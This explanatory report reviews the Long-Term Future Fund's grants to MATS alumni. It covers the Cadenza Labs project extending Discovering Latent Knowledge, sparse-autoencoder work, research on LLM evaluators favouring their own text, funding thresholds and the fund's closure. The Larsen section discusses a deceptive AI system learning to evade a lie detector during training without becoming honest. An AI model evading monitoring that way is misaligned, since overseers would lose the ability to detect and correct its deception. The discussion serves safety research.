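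Among grants whose stated purpose names MATS, funding for alumni research fell from $405,480 in the first report to $139,221 in the second. Part of the drop occurs because these totals exclude new one-year grants to Pochinkov ($71,695) and Udell ($80,000), which Zhang and colleagues list with descriptions that do not mention the program. Compared with their earlier grants, Pochinkov's monthly rate fell from about $8,300 to $6,000 and Udell's from $8,300 to $6,700, even though Udell's second grant also had to cover computing costs.

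### Larsen's two questions

Thomas Larsen's write-up of the four-person team is the fullest account of how a manager judged one of these grants. Larsen asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely the team was to succeed.

The team wanted to extend *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues. A language model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in that space that separates statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false. They searched for it using the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one. If the method worked reliably, it could reveal that a model was lying.

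Larsen considered the general problem important but did not expect this approach to contribute much to a full solution. At best, it might slightly improve monitoring. A company that found its system was deceptive could either stop or train the system until it no longer triggered the detector. Larsen expected the detector to fail under such training, because the system could learn to evade it without becoming honest. Larsen still saw some value in revealing the problem without fixing it, since a clear warning could help persuade people to stop making systems more capable.

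Larsen was also lukewarm about the team's chances. The four had done reasonable work at MATS, including the start of a replication of the paper, but their application was not very specific. Larsen picked out two of their ideas. One was to connect the method to mechanistic interpretability. The other was to test two statements at a time, which would give the method more rules to use, such as that "p and q" can never be more probable than p alone. Neither idea seemed amazing to Larsen, who expected most of the benefit to come from studying the model's internals, trying things and having better ideas along the way. None of the four had an established research record, although they had published several papers.

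Strong references from Burns and John Wentworth were the deciding factor. Burns was unusually well placed to judge an extension of the paper, but he also had an interest in seeing someone extend it. Larsen was generally enthusiastic about teams trying alignment research and wanted to give this one a chance. The grant cost about $7,000 per person per month.

The team later became Cadenza Labs. In May 2023, the fund granted Jonathan Ng $32,650 for the same project, bringing its total spending on the project to $200,130. Neither payout report describes the project's results, so the fund has not published a check on Larsen's predictions.

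### The case for funding independent research

A grant like Gillen's makes sense if the scholar has a promising project, no suitable job is open, and the stipend will lead to useful research or a career. The managers had doubts about all three conditions.

The fund's managers often funded projects that did not excite them. Oliver Habryka strongly disagreed with most of Turner's research directions but still counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years, because the work kept producing more insight than he had expected. A grant can be as much a way to test the researcher as to support the idea. That reasoning is harder to apply to MATS alumni, who usually had a much shorter record than Turner.

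The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, from August 2023, describes a common borderline case. A recent graduate asks for a 6- to 12-month stipend to pursue a project that a fairly prominent mentor likes but the fund's managers do not. Linchuan Zhang thought the typical application of this kind would have narrowly passed before November 2022 and narrowly failed afterwards. Pochinkov, Gillen and Udell all received their first grants in the last two months of the easier period. The timing helped them, though their applications may have been stronger than the typical one.

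A funder can't easily know whether a suitable job was open. In February 2023 the fund gave $50,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had come through ARENA, another AI safety training program, for six months of interpretability research. Larsen also encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs, arguing that "working at an org is generally more productive than independent research". But competition was stiff, and Larsen thought it likely that no organization would hire Bloom, in which case paying for independent research seemed a great use of money.

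The weak point in this reasoning is that the people a funder most wants to support are also the people organizations most want to hire. A stipend adds most for someone who can do good research but cannot get a job, and such people are common only when jobs are scarce. Jobs probably were scarce at the time. In the comments under the second report, someone replying for the fund counted only a handful of active organizations doing technical AI safety work.

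Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 toward nine months of a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund's managers preferred Mukobi to MATS graduates close to the funding cutoff. They thought Mukobi was more self-motivated than the median MATS graduate and better at choosing research directions without help. They also believed that studying for a master's is easier on a person than independent research, because universities offer more social support and protection for mental health. A degree is also useful to someone who later wants a PhD or a job in policy.

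The managers conceded that MATS extension scholars might get more relevant mentoring. Mukobi later produced several publications, got into four of six PhD programs and graduated early, which saved the fund money. One success doesn't show that degrees are generally the better choice, and the comparison was with marginal graduates, not the strongest. Still, the comparison suggests that the managers saw working alone as a real disadvantage, particularly for people who needed direction. MATS's own follow-up of its 5.1 scholars gives mixed evidence on this point. Most had published something, but three of the 18 who took part were unemployed.

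### Sparse autoencoders

The fund's best-known interpretability result came from a group that included Hoagy Cunningham, a MATS scholar, and Logan Smith, who publishes as Logan Riggs. They worked on the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that the model represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread across many neurons and overlaps with others.

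Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a small second network to separate the features. This network, a sparse autoencoder, takes a list of numbers x from inside the language model and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then tries to rebuild the original as x̂ = Mᵀc. Each row of the table M is a candidate feature, and each number in c gives the strength of one feature. Training adjusts M and b to minimize

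‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows when many features are active at once, so the network learns to reconstruct each input from only a few. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two terms. The group mostly used two small open models, and one training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so people living on stipends could afford to do the work.

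To test whether the features made sense, the group had GPT-4 describe what activated each one and GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The correlation between predicted and real activity was the feature's score. On average, the features scored higher than single neurons, random directions and the results of older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in the later layers and almost disappeared in the last. Individual scores varied a lot, from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five features in one layer.

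The autoencoders also lost information. When the group replaced one layer's activity with the reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

The paper's acknowledgments list the LTFF as Smith's funder. For Cunningham, they credit only MATS, but Zhang and colleagues state that the fund supported Cunningham for the same work. Cunningham's stipend was partly for drafting a paper, and this paper came out in September 2023, so the grants database's date of July 2023 for the stipend is more plausible than October.

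Neither researcher's earlier grants were for sparse autoencoders. Smith received $40,000 in January 2022 to build language model tools for researchers and another $40,000 that September to study how training shapes values. Cunningham received $20,000 in October 2022 for research on preventing hidden messages in a model's internal representations. The fund kept supporting both of them and they found a better project, which is some of the best evidence for funding people whose current project is not obviously promising.

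Zhang considered the work on sparse autoencoders, by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field read a draft of the second report and strongly disagreed with its account of the independent work. The critic thought Anthropic's paper, published around the same time, was much more valuable because, unlike the independent paper, it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on the method. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it. A commenter on the report asked whether the critic had a conflict of interest, and Zhang replied that the person did not work at Anthropic.

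If the critic is right that Anthropic would have published at about the same time anyway, the field would have had the method without the LTFF's money, and the fund mostly contributed independent confirmation and trained researchers. The training may have been quite valuable, as Zhang believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders.

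Researchers still cite both papers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists them next to each other. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work that uses the method to remove knowledge from models, filter training data and improve search.

It is less certain than it was in 2023 that the features mean what they appear to mean. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders in which either the feature directions or their patterns of activity were random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and did about as well at editing a model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). Cunningham and colleagues had relied on similar tests. The new results show that high scores on such tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found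 what the model uses, though they do not prove that the features are meaningless.

### Models that recognize their own writing

Developers often use a language model to grade its own output or another model's. In a project at MATS, Arjun Panickssery studied whether a model gives its own text higher marks because it recognizes the text as its own.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and asked which was better or which it had written. They asked every question twice with the order reversed, because the models tended to favor a summary based on its position in the pair. Reversing the order changed Llama 2's preference in 89% of cases and GPT-4's in 25%.

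GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model was at recognizing its own text, the more it preferred that text, in a roughly linear relationship. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers treated this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

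A model might also prefer its own summaries because they are better. For the NeurIPS version, Panickssery and colleagues had people compare the summaries. The human judges preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, a much weaker preference than GPT-4 showed for its own summaries.

The LTFF's part in this result is smaller than the payout report might suggest. The April 2024 version acknowledges funding from the Schmidt family's philanthropy, Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation, but not from the LTFF. The fund awarded Panickssery the $34,100 only in March 2024, when most of the research must already have been done. The stipend more likely supported revisions and later work.

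Later research has reduced the estimated size of the bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated experiments from four papers, including this one. They suspected that a model that cannot answer a question is also a poor judge of answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer more or less by chance. They therefore replaced that answer with an equally poor one from a different model, and counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own.

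On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the bias that the original methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In one test, Google's Gemma 2 still favored its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points. The average covers all four papers, so it does not give a corrected figure for Panickssery's experiments. It also does not establish whether better recognition strengthens any bias that remains.

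### How the funding bar moved

The manager in charge of an application scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the application if the average was above a threshold. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, the threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 in August 2023. It peaked in September and then eased as donations came in.

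Many applications scored close to the funding bar, so even small changes to it on the 11-point scale mattered. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the bar set in late 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. Scores away from the bar were imprecise because managers used them mainly to decide whether an application should pass, not to rank the good ones.

The fund first raised its threshold because the whole field had less money. The later increases came because the fund itself was short of cash. In August 2023 it estimated that it needed about $5 million over six months to return to a threshold of 2.5, and $7.5 million to return to 2.0. Its reserves and firm promises totaled only about $1 million.

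In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalized versions of applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One requested $60,000 for six months of independent research on deception in language models. The applicant had published at major machine learning venues and expanded a volunteer program from 20 people to more than 150. Many scholars who had just finished MATS would have had fewer accomplishments than this applicant.

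The fund applied a stricter test to mechanistic interpretability partly because of its own success. Zhang and colleagues credit recent advances, including some by LTFF grantees, with attracting other funders and employers. As recently as early 2023, Larsen described Bloom's branch of interpretability as neglected.

### The fund's closure and its successor

The same change in the field helped end the fund. Caleb Parikh, its last leader, gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. When the fund started in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety. By 2026, other funders had large programs for technical research and career changes, and the fund's managers had other work they considered more valuable. Parikh also thought full-time grantmakers struggle to learn a field deeply because they spend too little time doing research or building organizations.

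The fund operated within the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some of the grants that Parikh was most excited about were also legally complex or risky for its reputation. Parikh's examples include grants to individuals, which is the kind most MATS alumni received.

Parikh did not want a new team to inherit the fund's name, because its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform started by Habryka that also accepts applications from individuals. About $0.9 million more was to start the Transformative AI Fund.

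The new fund has a full-time team, and individuals can apply at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, a range that would cover most of the earlier alumni grants. However, the fund's starting money would pay for fewer than 20 people if each received as much as Pochinkov did in his first grant.

The new fund also has a different priority. In its launch announcement, EA Funds argues that there are already many fellowships, research programs and training grants for individuals, and that the field lacks new organizations able to hire people. A founder like Rumbelow fits that priority better than a scholar who wants six months to continue a project alone. Applicants cannot yet tell from the new fund's decisions how much this matters in practice. Donors also lack a record to judge, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience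 Fund* (2026) puts off an evaluation until early 2027, when the fund should have one.
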